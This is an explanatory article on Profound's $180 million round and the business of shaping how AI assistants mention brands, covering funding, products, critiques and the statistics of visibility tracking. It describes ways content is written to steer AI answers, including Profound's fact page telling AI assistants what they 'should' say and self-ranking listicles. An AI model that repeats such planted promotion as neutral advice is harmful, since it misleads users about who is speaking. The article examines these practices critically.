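# Profound's $180 million funding round and the business of brand visibility in AI answers

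## The September 2026 round and what Profound sells

Profound is a New York software company that sells brands information about how AI assistants describe them and tools for changing those descriptions. On 15 September 2026 it announced that it had raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion. It tracks answer engines, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity that reply to a question with a written answer instead of a list of links. A shoe company can look up its own place in a list of Google links, but finding out what ChatGPT writes about its shoes in a few million private conversations is much harder.

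Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins led the round together. *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report of the deal, also names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as investors. AlleyWatch (2026), which lists New York funding deals daily, names the same four firms. Everything-PR's *Profound Valuation* (2026) adds Saga Ventures, Evantic and South Park Commons from the company's press release. Its figures for the round match those in the other sources, but its enthusiasm should be read with caution because Everything-PR is a public-relations trade site that carries a PR firm's advertisements, and PR firms sell services in this same market.

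All seven of these investors already held stakes in Profound. Everything-PR considers this the best sign in the company's funding history, since each fund came back at a higher price. But a higher price also raises the paper value of their earlier stakes, and none of the named investors assessed the price without already owning part of the company.

If the $1.8 billion valuation includes the new cash (post-money), as headline valuations usually do, the investors bought 10 percent of the company. If it excludes the cash (pre-money), they bought about 9.1 percent. Everything-PR puts the rise since February at 80 percent, from $1 billion to $1.8 billion, but on the post-money reading $180 million of that increase is the new investment. Without it, the investors valued the existing business at $1.62 billion, 62 percent more than its valuation after the February round, which is still a large rise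 for less than seven months.

Profound says it will spend the money on an applied AI lab in New York and San Francisco. According to Everything-PR's account of the release, the lab studies how well frontier models (the most capable ones available) do marketing work. It also plans to post-train models, which means training existing models further, in this case for marketing. And it is building a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to check whether a model can understand a business, weigh conflicting market signals and produce good marketing work. Because Profound will be testing its own models on its own benchmark, outsiders will need to check the results. Spending some of the money on making models is a change of direction. When Profound (2025) announced its $35 million round the year before, the money was for automation features, content generation and expansion abroad.

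### Five rounds in two years

| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $3.5 million | Accounts differ | Not disclosed |
| Series A | June 2025 | $20 million | Kleiner Perkins | Not disclosed |
| Series B | 12 August 2025 | $35 million | Sequoia Capital | Not disclosed |
| Series C | 24 February 2026 | $96 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | $1 billion |
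| Series D | 15 September 2026 | $180 million | Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins | $1.8 billion |

These sums total $334.5 million, and the last round raised more than the previous four together. AlleyWatch rounds the total to $335 million, and Stanciuc puts it at "more than" that. The small excess probably dates from February, when Profound (2026) gave its running total as more than $155 million, although the four rounds up to then add up to $154.5 million. Rounding or a small amount of unannounced funding would explain the gap.

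Readers can easily pick up two errors from the coverage. Stanciuc wrote that the investors who led the September round had between them led three of Profound's four rounds. They did lead three (the Series A, B and D), but there have been five rounds, and Stanciuc's count seems to omit the seed. The second error is dating Profound's rise to "unicorn" status (a private company worth at least $1 billion) to September. Profound became a unicorn in February 2026, as Lazarus (2026) reported that day in *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*.

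The seed round is the least clear of the five. Profound's fact page credits it to Khosla Ventures, while Sacra's *Profound*, a profile of the company, lists South Park Commons first among the seed investors. The amount is easier to check. Fortune (2025) reported total funding of $58.5 million after the Series B, and subtracting the $35 million and $20 million rounds leaves $3.5 million for the seed round.

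Profound's founders listed their Series A backers in *$20M to pioneer Answer Engine Optimization*. The backers included NVentures, the investment arm of the chipmaker Nvidia, and several individuals, including Karim Atiyeh of the finance-software company Ramp. Ramp also appears in nearly every list of Profound's customers. Startups often sell to the companies their backers work for, and this isn't improper, but a famous customer is weaker evidence of demand when someone from that company holds shares in the startup.

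Profound began at South Park Commons, a community for founders who haven't yet settled on what to build. James Cadwallader, who had earlier founded the influencer-marketing firm Kyra, joined as a fellow in January 2024. According to Everything-PR's *James Cadwallader* (2026), he had met Dylan Babbs at the community's New York office before the fellowship started. They founded Profound in August 2024, with Cadwallader as chief executive and Babbs as chief technology officer. Lazarus reported that by February 2026 Profound was worth a billion dollars and had fewer than 120 employees.

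### How an answer engine comes to name a brand

For about 25 years, getting found online has largely meant search engine optimisation (SEO), work done to make a website rank higher in search results. SEO specialists find out which phrases customers type, write pages that match them and try to get other sites to link to those pages, because search engines treat links as a sign of quality. Answer engine optimisation (AEO), also called generative engine optimisation (GEO), is work done to make a brand appear more often or more favourably in AI answers.

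What a brand can optimise depends on how the answer is produced. For example, a shopper might ask an answer engine for running shoes for flat feet under $150. The brands that follow are invented.

Part of the answer comes from the model's training, which happened before the shopper asked the question. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and in the process it picks up which names tend to occur near which subjects. If thousands of reviews and forum threads discuss a brand called Halden alongside flat feet, "Halden" becomes a likely continuation when somebody asks about flat feet. The model contains no ranked list of shoe brands that Halden could apply to join. The training text also stops at some date, so the model has no information about shoes that came out later. A model that can't search could still answer the shopper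 from these associations, but it would sometimes recommend shoes that shops no longer stock.

Most answer engines can also search the web, and a shopping question tends to trigger a search. The system writes its own queries, often several at once, such as one for stability shoes in general, one for flat feet and one for shoes below $150. The trade calls this a query fan-out. The queries can also depend on what the system has stored about the user. Profound's *How does personal context change LLM responses?* covers 2,240 shopping answers from ChatGPT and a second AI system, Muse Spark. Details about a user's work, hobbies and existing equipment changed both the searches and the products recommended, even when the user had stated no product preference. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different recommendations. Profound has a commercial interest in this finding, since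 it makes AI answers look like something brands need help with, but the finding is also what one would expect from a system that writes its own queries.

The next step is retrieval, in which the engine fetches and reads web pages before it writes. Its searches return candidate pages, and it copies passages from some of them into the text that the model works from. A page may be left out because it ranks too low in the search or because its owner has blocked crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather text for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search, so a site can allow one and block the other.

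Profound and its backers differ in emphasis on how much of the old SEO work carries over at this step. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Profound*, which explains the firm's investment, says that the traffic, links and clicks behind traditional SEO now "carry less weight". Cadwallader told Lazarus that he very much disagrees with the idea that SEO is dead, and that his business is "built on the shoulders of SEO". The mechanism supports Cadwallader's view, at least for answers that involve a search, because the model doesn't read pages that the search doesn't turn up.

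Finally, the model writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, using the question, the retrieved passages and its training. It picks each one at random, weighted by probability, so the answer to the same question can mention Halden on Monday and omit it on Tuesday, even if nothing has changed at Halden.

Suppose the finished answer recommends two shoes, the Halden Arc and the Torvo Steady, and links to a running magazine's test of both. It also explains how to check for flat arches and links to a guide on the website of a third shoemaker, Pell, without naming Pell in the text. Halden and Torvo each have a mention, which is the appearance of a brand's name in the text of an answer. The magazine and Pell each have a citation, which is a link to a web page given as the source. If Pell counted only citations, it would think it was doing well, even though shoppers who don't click the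 link won't learn from the answer that Pell makes shoes. The answer recommends Halden's shoe without linking to Halden's site, so Halden's web team will see no visit from the answer and may never know about the recommendation.

A brand that wants to change an engine's answer can revise the pages the engine retrieves, which may have an effect as soon as the engine retrieves the new version. It can also try to change what people write about it across the web, in the hope that the next generation of models will train on that text, but this takes much longer.

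Profound also practices answer engine optimization (AEO) on its own behalf. Its fact page is addressed to AI assistants and includes a list of what models "should" write when someone asks about the company, for instance that it is "a leading platform for Answer Engine Optimization". The page puts the answers Profound wants where crawlers will find them. The June 2026 version gives the valuation as $1 billion, so an engine that relied on it after the September round would have understated the valuation by $800 million.

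### What the product does, in the order it grew

MarTech Series described an early version of Profound that was mostly a monitoring tool. It handled more than 100 million AI search queries a month and had customers in 18 countries and six languages. By June 2026 the company claimed over 30 languages and 150 regions on its fact page, and the product had expanded from monitoring to writing and, more recently, running campaigns.

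Profound's original tool is Answer Engine Insights. It sends answer engines prompts that a brand's customers might use and stores the answers. A dashboard shows how often the answers mention the brand, how favourably they describe it, how high it ranks among the brands named, which pages they cite and how competitors fare on the same prompts. The two main summary measures are the visibility score, which is the share of sampled answers that mention the brand, and share of voice, which is the brand's mentions as a share of all mentions of the brands under comparison. The tool covers each engine separately. One reason to do so is that different models rely on largely distinct sets of sources, according to research by Profound that Lazarus cites.

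Accounts differ on how Profound collects the answers. According to its fact page, the company captures them from the browser, as a consumer would see them, and not through APIs, which programs use to send requests to each other. SiliconANGLE's *Profound raises $96M at $1B valuation for AI discovery monitoring platform* (2026) describes software that queries "multiple AI answer engines and model endpoints", and an endpoint is an API address. Profound may do both, or the reporter may have been imprecise. The method matters because an answer from an API can differ from the one a shopper sees on screen.

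Profound also sells estimates of what people ask AI assistants, under the names Conversation Explorer and Prompt Volumes, to help brands choose which questions to track. The estimates are based on real conversations with AI assistants, hundreds of millions of them by the company's count, from panel members who have agreed twice to share them. They show which topics come up, what people seem to want when they raise them, and how interest changes over time, with breakdowns by region and demographic group. SEO specialists have long had similar estimates of how many people search Google for a given phrase.

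Agent Analytics tracks visits to the brand's own website. The "agents" are crawlers and other bots that visit the site, not the Profound Agents of 2026. The product uses server logs, the records a website's computers keep of every request for a page, to show which pages AI crawlers visit and how often they return. It also shows the human visitors who arrive from AI assistants and what share of them buy or sign up. Ordinary analytics tools such as Google's depend on code that runs in a visitor's browser. Many crawlers never run that code, so these tools mostly miss them.

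By August 2025 Profound also had a writing feature called Actions. It produced comparison articles and social posts that the company advertised as "built for bots not humans", although people read the same web pages. Profound has since added two smaller tools. Shopping Analysis records which products appear in shopping answers, with what images and in what position. Content Optimization suggests how to make a customer's live page or unpublished draft more visible to answer engines.

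Profound Agents came out of beta with the Series C on 24 February 2026, when Profound said that over 500 customers were already using them daily. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a job of several steps without a person directing each one. Profound said customers had been exporting its data into separate automation tools to act on it, and it wanted that work to happen inside its own product. An agent takes in the visibility data and rules set by the customer, and produces draft articles, updates to a company's reference material, reports, or requests for someone to review something. According to the February release, MongoDB, a database company, was automating its visibility reports, and Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, was putting AEO-optimised lists of questions and answers on hundreds of pages.

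Aim followed on 2 July 2026. One Everything-PR article describes it as an always-on background agent for marketing teams, and the other as a feature that plans AI visibility work. By the second description, Aim uses the same tracking data as Answer Engine Insights to produce a plan that customers would otherwise have to make themselves from the dashboard.

Brands use Ads Studio to build and manage paid advertisements on AI search platforms. Profound's other products are all meant to influence the part of the answer that nobody can buy directly.

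Profound introduced AI Marketer with the September round. It scans a brand's data, analyses AI answers and assigns the resulting work to sub-agents, which each do one piece. A companion tool, Context Manager, takes in the brand's positioning (what it wants to be known for, and to whom) and keeps an up-to-date version for the agents to use. Without this, the agents could keep promoting last year's product line. AI Marketer looks more like an expanded version of Aim than a separate product, since its page address on Profound's website ends in "aim" and the initials fit. On 3 December, Profound (2026) also announced tools for tracking the personal AI agents that shop on people's behalf.

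It is unclear how much of this happens without a person checking it. Profound calls its agents "autonomous workers". Everything-PR, which advises buyers to ask every vendor whether its agents publish content or only recommend it, says more modestly that Profound's agents "can draft and report". SiliconANGLE mentions agents that trigger a customer's internal review, so at least some customers evidently have an editor check the work. The amount of checking probably depends on the rules each customer writes.

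### Who the customers are

All the customer numbers come from Profound. In August 2025 it claimed more than 2,000 marketers at over 500 organisations. In February 2026 it claimed more than 700 enterprises, including over 10 percent of the Fortune 500, and in September more than 1,000 enterprise brands and about a third of the Fortune 100. Everything-PR notes that nobody has independently audited the September figures.

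The numbers surely reflect growth, but they aren't directly comparable because the unit changes. One enterprise can own dozens of brands, as do Estée Lauder and the drinks group Campari, two of the customers in the September release. If Profound switched from counting companies to counting brands, the switch would explain some of the rise from 700 to 1,000. The Fortune figures also use different bases. Ten percent of the Fortune 500 is 50 companies and a third of the Fortune 100 is about 33, so the September claim could already have been true in February.

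The customer names are still impressive. Walmart, Target, U.S. Bank, Figma, MongoDB and Ramp were on the list by February, and the September release added Comcast, Royal Bank of Canada, Zoom and ServiceNow, among others. Most of them have large marketing departments that could have bought from an established SEO supplier. The lists don't show how much each customer uses Profound, which sells self-serve plans to small teams as well as contracts to large companies. A Fortune 100 company with one team on a trial budget would count the same as one that gave it to every marketer, though the second would bring in far more revenue.

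## Three views of the business

Profound's customers have decided that AI answers are worth paying to monitor. Its backers think it is building something every marketer will need. Sceptics, many of whom work in search, think it sells old work under a new name. Critics concerned about users worry that it might succeed in making brands more visible in AI answers.

### The backers

Cadwallader, Anas Biad of Sequoia and Sachin Patel of Lightspeed make roughly the same argument, and all three have a financial interest in it:

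1. Buyers are moving from search engines to AI assistants.
2. An AI answer names only a few brands, so a brand that is missing from it loses sales.
3. A company can measure what the answers contain, and can change it.
4. Several assistants will go on competing, and brands will want one view of all of them.
5. So a company independent of the assistants can become the marketer's main system.

Patel told Lazarus that a "massive migration" of consumer attention from search engines to answer engines is under way. Cadwallader was more specific in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *From SEO to Agent-Led Growth*, saying he expects AI to matter most for purchases that take research, such as cars, consumer electronics and white goods. This is easier to believe than a claim about all shopping, since few people research small purchases such as chewing gum.

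The second premise rests on a difference in format. A shopper who dislikes the first link on a results page can try the next one, but when an AI answer recommends only two shoes, a third shoemaker has no lower position where the shopper might find it. Lightspeed (2026), explaining its February investment, extends this argument to software agents that shop for people. One recommendation to such an agent may complete the purchase, and the losing brand never gets a visit in which to change the customer's mind. In *History in the Making*, Cheng (2026) gives Kleiner Perkins's much shorter reason for investing, which is that brands "are defined by how AI talks about them".

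Lightspeed calls Profound's analytics a "wedge", a first product that helps sell others. A marketing team sees how rarely AI answers mention its brand, gets worried and wants a tool to fix the problem. Lightspeed calls older marketing software "read-only" because it shows data and leaves the work to people, and calls Profound "read-write" because it also does the work. If this is right, Profound can charge for the labour as well as the dashboard, and customers will find it harder to leave.

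The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. According to TBPN Digest's *Profound raises $96M Series C at $1B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview, Cadwallader expects answer engines to stay fragmented, unlike search, which consolidated around Google. OpenAI has little reason to build a tool that helps a shoe brand do better in Gemini, so an independent company could build one instead. Profound would then become what Patel calls the marketer's "system of record", the place a department treats as the authoritative version of its data. Profound's founders made much the same promise in February: "One system. One source of truth." The model is Salesforce, whose software many sales departments use to keep track of customers. Cadwallader named it as his inspiration to Goldman (2025), in *Profound raises $35M as Sequoia backs its ambitious bid*.

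Biad told Goldman that Sequoia's big bet was on the two founders, a reason that doesn't depend on any of these premises. He praised how fast they had built the product and won customers. In Profound's announcement of that round, he made the larger claim that the company provides "critical infrastructure every company will need". An investor can hold both views. If AEO turns out to be a fad, good founders may still build something else with the money, but a customer who has signed a contract for AEO software has no similar protection.

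### The sceptics

The sceptics include Google's search staff, SEO practitioners and some publishers. Their case, put as strongly as possible, runs as follows:

1. Answer engines find web pages through search rankings, so the work that raises a page in search also gets it into answers. AEO is SEO renamed.
2. Answers vary so much from one request to the next that visibility scores are largely noise.
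3. The assistants' owners have the real usage data, and established software firms have the customers. If the market turns out to be valuable, they will take it.

Google has argued the first point for at least a year. Danny Sullivan and John Mueller, who explain Google Search to website owners, said on a Google podcast in December 2025 that optimising for AI is the same as SEO or, if anything, a subset of it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Danny Sullivan & John Mueller On SEO For AI* (2025). Their colleagues Gary Illyes and Cherry Prommawin told a conference that AEO and GEO need no separate framework, Search Engine Journal reports. A Google vice-president told marketing chiefs that "good SEO is good GEO", a slogan that PPC Land's *Good SEO is still all you need for AI* traces through several of the company's spokesmen. In May Google (2026) announced an official guide for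 site owners with a section of "mythbusting" about AEO and GEO. The Decoder's *Google says GEO and AEO are a myth* interpreted the guide as a criticism of the consultants and toolmakers who sell such strategies.

The slogan rests on the retrieval step, since Google's AI features send their fan-out queries through its ordinary ranking systems.

Practitioners make the same point more bluntly. Manic (2026), in *AI Search Only Feels New If Your SEO Was Shallow*, describes SEO and AI search as "two different races, almost the same training" and thinks people argue over the names to avoid admitting that they skipped the fundamentals. Purcell (2026), in *Marketing to the machines*, calls most of the GEO industry "yesterday's snake oil in a new bottle". Purcell co-founded the magazine Man of Many, so his view is that of a publisher whose pages the engines read.

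These people have interests too. SEO practitioners would like clients to keep buying SEO, and Google would like websites to keep building for Google. Google's staff can also speak with authority only about Google's own products, not about how ChatGPT or Claude chooses pages. Microsoft's Bing disagrees with Google on the question, as Search Engine Roundtable's *There Is Nothing Special To Do For Generative AI Responses In Search* (2026) notes. Hobo's *Good SEO is Good GEO*, by an SEO practitioner, accepts the slogan in principle but makes a large exception for new companies. One that works only on its own site can stay invisible for months in AI Overviews, the written summaries in Google's results, because Google takes its context from places it trusts more, such as LinkedIn, YouTube and Reddit.

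Cadwallader's reply has softened over time. The organisers of a 2025 SEO conference summarised his talk, *Introducing: AX*, as an argument that AI agents would make traditional SEO obsolete. By February 2026 he was defending SEO to Lazarus, though he said his own field "is way bigger". In the Sequoia Capital interview he called "it's just SEO" the biggest misconception in the field, but granted that the levers are similar and that ranking in a search index still matters. He gives three reasons for thinking the work is different.

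SEO produces pages for an algorithm to find and a person to read, whereas a language model both finds and reads an AEO page. People mostly stop at the top four or five search results, but when Cadwallader asked ChatGPT to find a showerhead, it used 65 web pages. A page in fortieth place would be nearly worthless in ordinary search but might still affect that answer. The engines also favour different sources. Cadwallader says Gemini relies on YouTube, while ChatGPT tends to use Reddit for consumer questions and LinkedIn for business ones.

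He told Carter (2026), in *Human in the Loop*, an interview on the site of the web-design company Wix, that about 53 percent of commercial questions to answer engines lead to a web search. The model would then answer the other 47 percent from its training alone. This supports his argument that the field is bigger than SEO, but it is awkward for his product, because a brand can't quickly change what a model learned in training.

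Lightspeed offers an anecdote that also suggests good SEO isn't enough. A company that had dominated a product category in traditional search found that its presence in AI answers was 3 percent. But Lightspeed doesn't name the company, and the low score could also come from an odd choice of prompts.

Sullivan's best answer to this comes from the early days of SEO, when, he recalled on the podcast, people made a separate version of a page for each search engine. The engines weren't different enough to justify the effort, and the differences shrank over time. If AI assistants converge in the same way, a brand will have much less need for a company that tracks each one. The assistants, which Cadwallader calls "different species", would have to stay different for years to support the price investors have paid.

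Sceptics can quote Profound itself on how noisy AI answers are. Cadwallader told Goldman that the differences between models change from week to week or month to month. The company's research, which Lazarus cites, found that up to 90 percent of the sources in AI answers can change over time. In August 2026 Search Engine Land, a trade site, reported that ChatGPT Search's citations of Reddit had fallen 86 percent in four days, which would have hurt any brand that had just built its plan around Reddit.

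Profound treats this movement as the reason to buy continuous tracking. A sceptic would say if a score moves this much by itself, a marketer can't tell whether last month's campaign did anything. Both views could be right, but about different measures. Asking the same question thousands of times averages out the randomness in a model's wording, but it doesn't help if the engine changes its sources halfway through the campaign, or if the prompts aren't ones customers use.

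Google and established software firms already pose a commercial threat to Profound. Sullivan and Mueller said that tracking for AI search needs to improve, including in Search Console, the free Google tool that shows site owners which searches bring up their pages. A good version would give brands part of what Profound sells for free, using real searches instead of sampled ones. But it would cover only Google, so the backers' argument for one view across all the assistants would still hold. The established software firms are a more serious threat because they can also track several assistants. Wix's interview with Cadwallader ends with an advertisement for Wix's own "AI tools for AI search".

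Habit may help these firms. Marketers still call the work SEO, according to Libert (2026) in *AI search is here, but marketers still call it SEO*. A company that treats AI visibility as part of SEO will probably ask its existing SEO supplier first.

### The critics on behalf of users

Journalists, consumer advocates and security researchers approach the business from the side of the person who typed the question. Their concern doesn't depend on whether Profound is a good investment:

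1. People read an AI answer as disinterested advice.
2. Companies now pay to shape those answers, and the user can't see that they have done so.
3. Some of the methods that work pass off promotion as independent judgement.
4. So users act on advertising without the warning that a label would give them.

An advertisement in a newspaper or on a results page normally carries a label. But when an assistant draws on a web page written by a brand, the reader sees a recommendation in the assistant's usual neutral tone. Purcell, drawing on reporting by Press Gazette, writes that the publishers Time and Axios have begun selling their prominence in AI answers to advertisers. Time's chief operating officer said of one product, "it's just marketing to the bots". That product never appears on the public web, so even a suspicious reader would have nothing to inspect. Purcell mainly objects that this is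 bad strategy, but the critics can use the example even if they object for other reasons.

Cadwallader himself supplies much of the rest of their case. Asked in the Sequoia Capital interview whether people try to game the assistants, he described the comparative listicle. A company publishes a list of the ten best firms in its field, puts itself first and fills the other places with weak competitors. He called this "self-serving content designed to give the appearance of impartial advice", but said it still works very effectively because models tend to look for a comparison that somebody has already made. He advises against the practice and expects models to penalize it eventually. When he shops with ChatGPT or Claude, he often tells it to ignore listicles and anything the brand itself has published, which most shoppers don't know to do.

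In the same interview, Cadwallader said that if people stop visiting websites, advertising will no longer pay for independent writing. He thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the incentive to publish will collapse within three years. The interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, objected that companies would still publish material for agents to read, and Cadwallader agreed that this was true of commercial content. The critics should worry more about this prospect, because if both are right, companies would keep publishing material about their products after independent reviewers had stopped.

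The company replies that it also corrects false statements about brands, which benefits users too. Cadwallader's example in TBPN Digest is a neobank (an online-only banking company). AI models were making incorrect claims about the neobank and FDIC insurance, the US government's protection for bank deposits. The error came from a third-party blog, Reddit posts and YouTube videos. The remedy was to get those sources corrected, comment on Reddit and publish authoritative pages. Profound's agents can now watch for such errors and draft emails to the sites responsible. Cadwallader gave a milder example at a conference in May. Models may keep repeating that Southwest Airlines doesn't assign seats, although the airline has dropped that policy. Web Summit's *How AI is rewriting the rules of brand discovery* (2026), an AI-written summary of the talk, calls this the "parrot problem".

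He also told Huang that a marketer's job is to equip the models to answer any question about a product, and "not to poison the models or manipulate" what they say. He told Goldman that brands use Profound to make highly structured content that people would probably find boring. By his account, that is the main reason nobody sees it.

The neobank example shows that the tools have an honest use, since a wrong answer about deposit insurance could cost somebody their savings. But it doesn't show how much of their use is honest. The same emails and Reddit comments would work just as well for a false claim, and the brand decides which errors to pursue. A bank has much more reason to correct an answer that understates its insurance than one that overstates it.

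### The questions that decide between them

The critics need the backers to be right about one thing. If nobody can change AI answers on purpose, users have little to fear from the people who try, and Profound's customers are the ones being misled. Five factual questions separate the three views:

1. **Can anyone measure a brand's place in AI answers?** If the scores can't distinguish a real change from chance, the backers' case fails early.
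2. **Can a company change what the answers say?** It also matters whether doing so takes anything beyond good SEO.
3. **Do AI answers bring customers?** A brand could appear in every answer and sell no more shoes.
4. **Is $1.8 billion a plausible price?** A useful product can still be a bad investment if Google or an established software firm gives most of it away.
5. **What does the work do to the advice users get?** Correcting errors would improve it, and a web full of self-ranking lists would make it worse.

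## Can a brand's place in AI answers be measured?

A tracker can measure how often AI answers mention a brand if it asks enough different questions enough times. Measuring where the brand ranks is much harder. It is also unclear how closely the answers a tracker collects resemble the ones customers get, and collecting more answers in the same way won't show this.

### From prompts to scores

Profound's Answer Engine Insights and other tracking tools send each assistant a chosen set of prompts, preferably many times, and count the brand names in the answers. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one vendor, Ranqo, does this. Kumar co-founded Ranqo, which sells a product similar to Profound's, and he warns readers to treat his findings as coming from a vendor.

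Ranqo sorts prompts into six types, and a brand's score depends heavily on the type. On average, a brand appeared in 23 percent of answers to broad questions such as "best running shoes" and in 11 percent of answers to questions about a specific problem, such as flat feet. It appeared in 97 percent of answers to prompts about a single brand, since an answer to a question about Nike will almost always mention Nike.

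A marketing team could therefore raise its score just by changing its prompts. If its 100 prompts are split evenly between broad questions and problem questions, Ranqo's averages imply a score of about 17 percent. If the team replaces ten of them with questions about its own brand, the score rises to about 25 percent.

Finding brand names in the answers is also difficult. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) searched Swiss answers for fixed lists of brands. This method misses a brand if the answer abbreviates its name, and it can count one by mistake if its name occurs inside another word. For example, a careless search for the shoemaker On, which is on the paper's sports goods list, would match parts of many other words. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) used a language model to extract the names and merge different names for the same thing. Two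 people checked 180 of the model's lists and found errors in about 1 percent.

Suppose a tracker collects 100 answers about running shoes. Halden appears in 30 of them, Torvo in 60 and Pell in 30. Halden comes first in 10 answers, second in 12 and third in 8. A program classifies 18 of Halden's 30 answers as favourable to the brand, 9 as neutral and 3 as unfavourable. The sentiment formula below is Ranqo's, and other vendors may use different weights.

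| Measure | Formula | Halden's result |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility score | Answers that mention the brand ÷ all answers | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| Share of voice | Brand's mentions ÷ mentions of all compared brands | 30 ÷ (30 + 60 + 30) = 25% |
| Average position | Sum of the brand's positions ÷ answers that mention it | (10×1 + 12×2 + 8×3) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.9 |
| Sentiment score | (Positive + half of neutral) ÷ mentions × 100 | (18 + 4.5) ÷ 30 × 100 = 75 |

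Share of voice depends on which competitors the marketer includes. If the tracker adds a fourth brand with 30 mentions, Halden's share falls from 25 to 20 percent, even though the answers haven't changed. Average position has a worse problem, because it ignores answers that leave the brand out. If Halden disappeared from the eight answers that list it third, its average position would improve to about 1.5 while its visibility score fell to 22 percent.

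Ranqo also combines results from the assistants into one score, weighting ChatGPT at 30 percent, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude at 20 percent each, and Grok at 10 percent. This can hide large changes on individual assistants. Kumar found that over five weeks, the mention rate of a brand called ParallelDots fell from 45 to 20 percent on ChatGPT, rose from 37 to 62 percent on Perplexity, and went from 24 to 26 percent on Claude. With Ranqo's weights rescaled to these three assistants, the combined score falls only from 37 to 34 percent.

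### How far a score moves by chance

A visibility score is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. The usual way to express its uncertainty is a 95 percent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of answers that mention the brand and n is the number of answers. For Halden, p is 0.30 and n is 100, so the interval runs from about 21 to 39 percent.

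Now suppose Halden publishes a new sizing guide, and the next month 38 of 100 answers mention the brand, up 8 points from the month before. Both months' scores are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 6.7 percentage points. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in nearly a quarter of such comparisons.

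The rise might be real, but 100 runs a month are too few to tell. With that many, the standard test would detect a true rise from 30 to 38 percent only about 22 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, Halden would need this many runs in each month:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30×0.70 + 0.38×0.62) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 550

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a rise half as large, from 30 to 34 percent, would take about 2,100 runs a month.

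Most repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent evidence, although these calculations treat every answer as if it were. Kumar looked at each combination of brand, prompt and assistant that Ranqo had run at least three times, leaving out prompts that named the brand. In 77.5 percent of these combinations, the brand either always appeared or never did.

Suppose Halden's 100 answers came from ten prompts run ten times each, and three of the prompts always led to answers that mentioned Halden while the other seven never did. The score would still be 30 percent, but the 90 repeat answers would have added nothing. Halden would have a sample of only ten of the questions shoppers might ask, and the interval would run from about 7 to 65 percent.

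That is the extreme case, and Kumar's figure probably makes it look more common than it is. A brand with a 10 percent chance of appearing will be missing from three runs in a row 73 percent of the time, so in some of his "never" cases the brand does appear occasionally. Still, the number of different prompts often matters more than the number of answers. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) examines whether earlier answers to a commercial question predict later ones, using nine families of questions. It describes its uncertainty estimates as approximate because nine is so few.

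If Halden tracks the same ten prompts every month, reruns can show whether the answers to those prompts have changed, but not how Halden does when people ask about shoes in other ways.

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times a day to track brands and eight times to track sources. In their data, the standard error of a brand's mention rate fell below 10 percentage points after seven runs. But that is an average across brands, and brands that appear in nearly all or almost none of the answers are easy to measure. A brand that appears in half the answers would have a standard error of about 19 points after seven independent runs, and such a brand has the most reason to watch its score. It would benefit more from the researchers' other advice, which is to use a large, varied set of prompts and average the results over two to four weeks.

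### Which results repeat

The best-known study of how AI answers vary appeared in January 2026. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research company, ran it with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells AI tracking. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. One prompt, quoted in Momentic's *SparkToro*, was a request for the best chef's knives for an amateur cook with less than $300 to spend. The volunteers pasted the answers into survey forms, and the product and brand names then had to be standardised.

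Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that, across 2,961 runs, two answers from ChatGPT or Google's AI to the same prompt had less than a 1 in 100 chance of containing the same list of brands. The same list in the same order appeared less than 0.1 percent of the time. Claude repeated itself slightly more often, but not enough to make its rankings useful.

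Profound could still measure visibility despite these numbers, because an identical list is a very strict test. If an assistant chose from ten brands and included each one independently 70 percent of the time, two of its answers would contain the same set of brands only about 0.4 percent of the time. Yet every brand would have a constant true visibility score of 70 percent, which a marketer could estimate by counting hundreds of answers but not by looking at single ones.

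*Study* (2026), a summary on the site ASCII, reports that Fishkin and O'Donnell similarly found that the share of answers naming a brand held up as a measure over 60 to 100 runs, contrary to their initial hypothesis. O'Donnell's company benefits from this conclusion, but it also profits from selling rankings, which he and Fishkin treat as mostly noise.

Later academic work also found partial agreement. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues gave 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with the location set to Germany and to the United States. They ran each combination 50 times over four days, which produced 60,000 answers. To compare two lists, they divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of eight brands with six in common would score 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, which was also the study's average. Only a fifth of the prompts were about products.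 The rest covered subjects such as health and science, so the results describe lists in general more than lists of brands.

The order of the items was less reliable. When the same assistant answered the same prompt twice, the two answers put different items first 32 percent of the time. This sometimes happened even when both lists contained the same items, so a brand can lose first place without losing any visibility.

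A ranking is trustworthy when one item is far ahead. In about seven cases out of ten, the item that most often came first led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs were nearly always enough to identify it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs picked the right leader only 51 percent of the time, and 25 runs only 60 percent. If Halden and Torvo are that close, a dashboard that ranks one of them first after eight runs will be wrong about half the time. The authors recommend reporting how often each of them comes first.

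Answers varied more between assistants than between repeated runs of the same one. When a prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, but Perplexity never mentioned it in 100 answers, which repeated runs on ChatGPT alone could not have shown.
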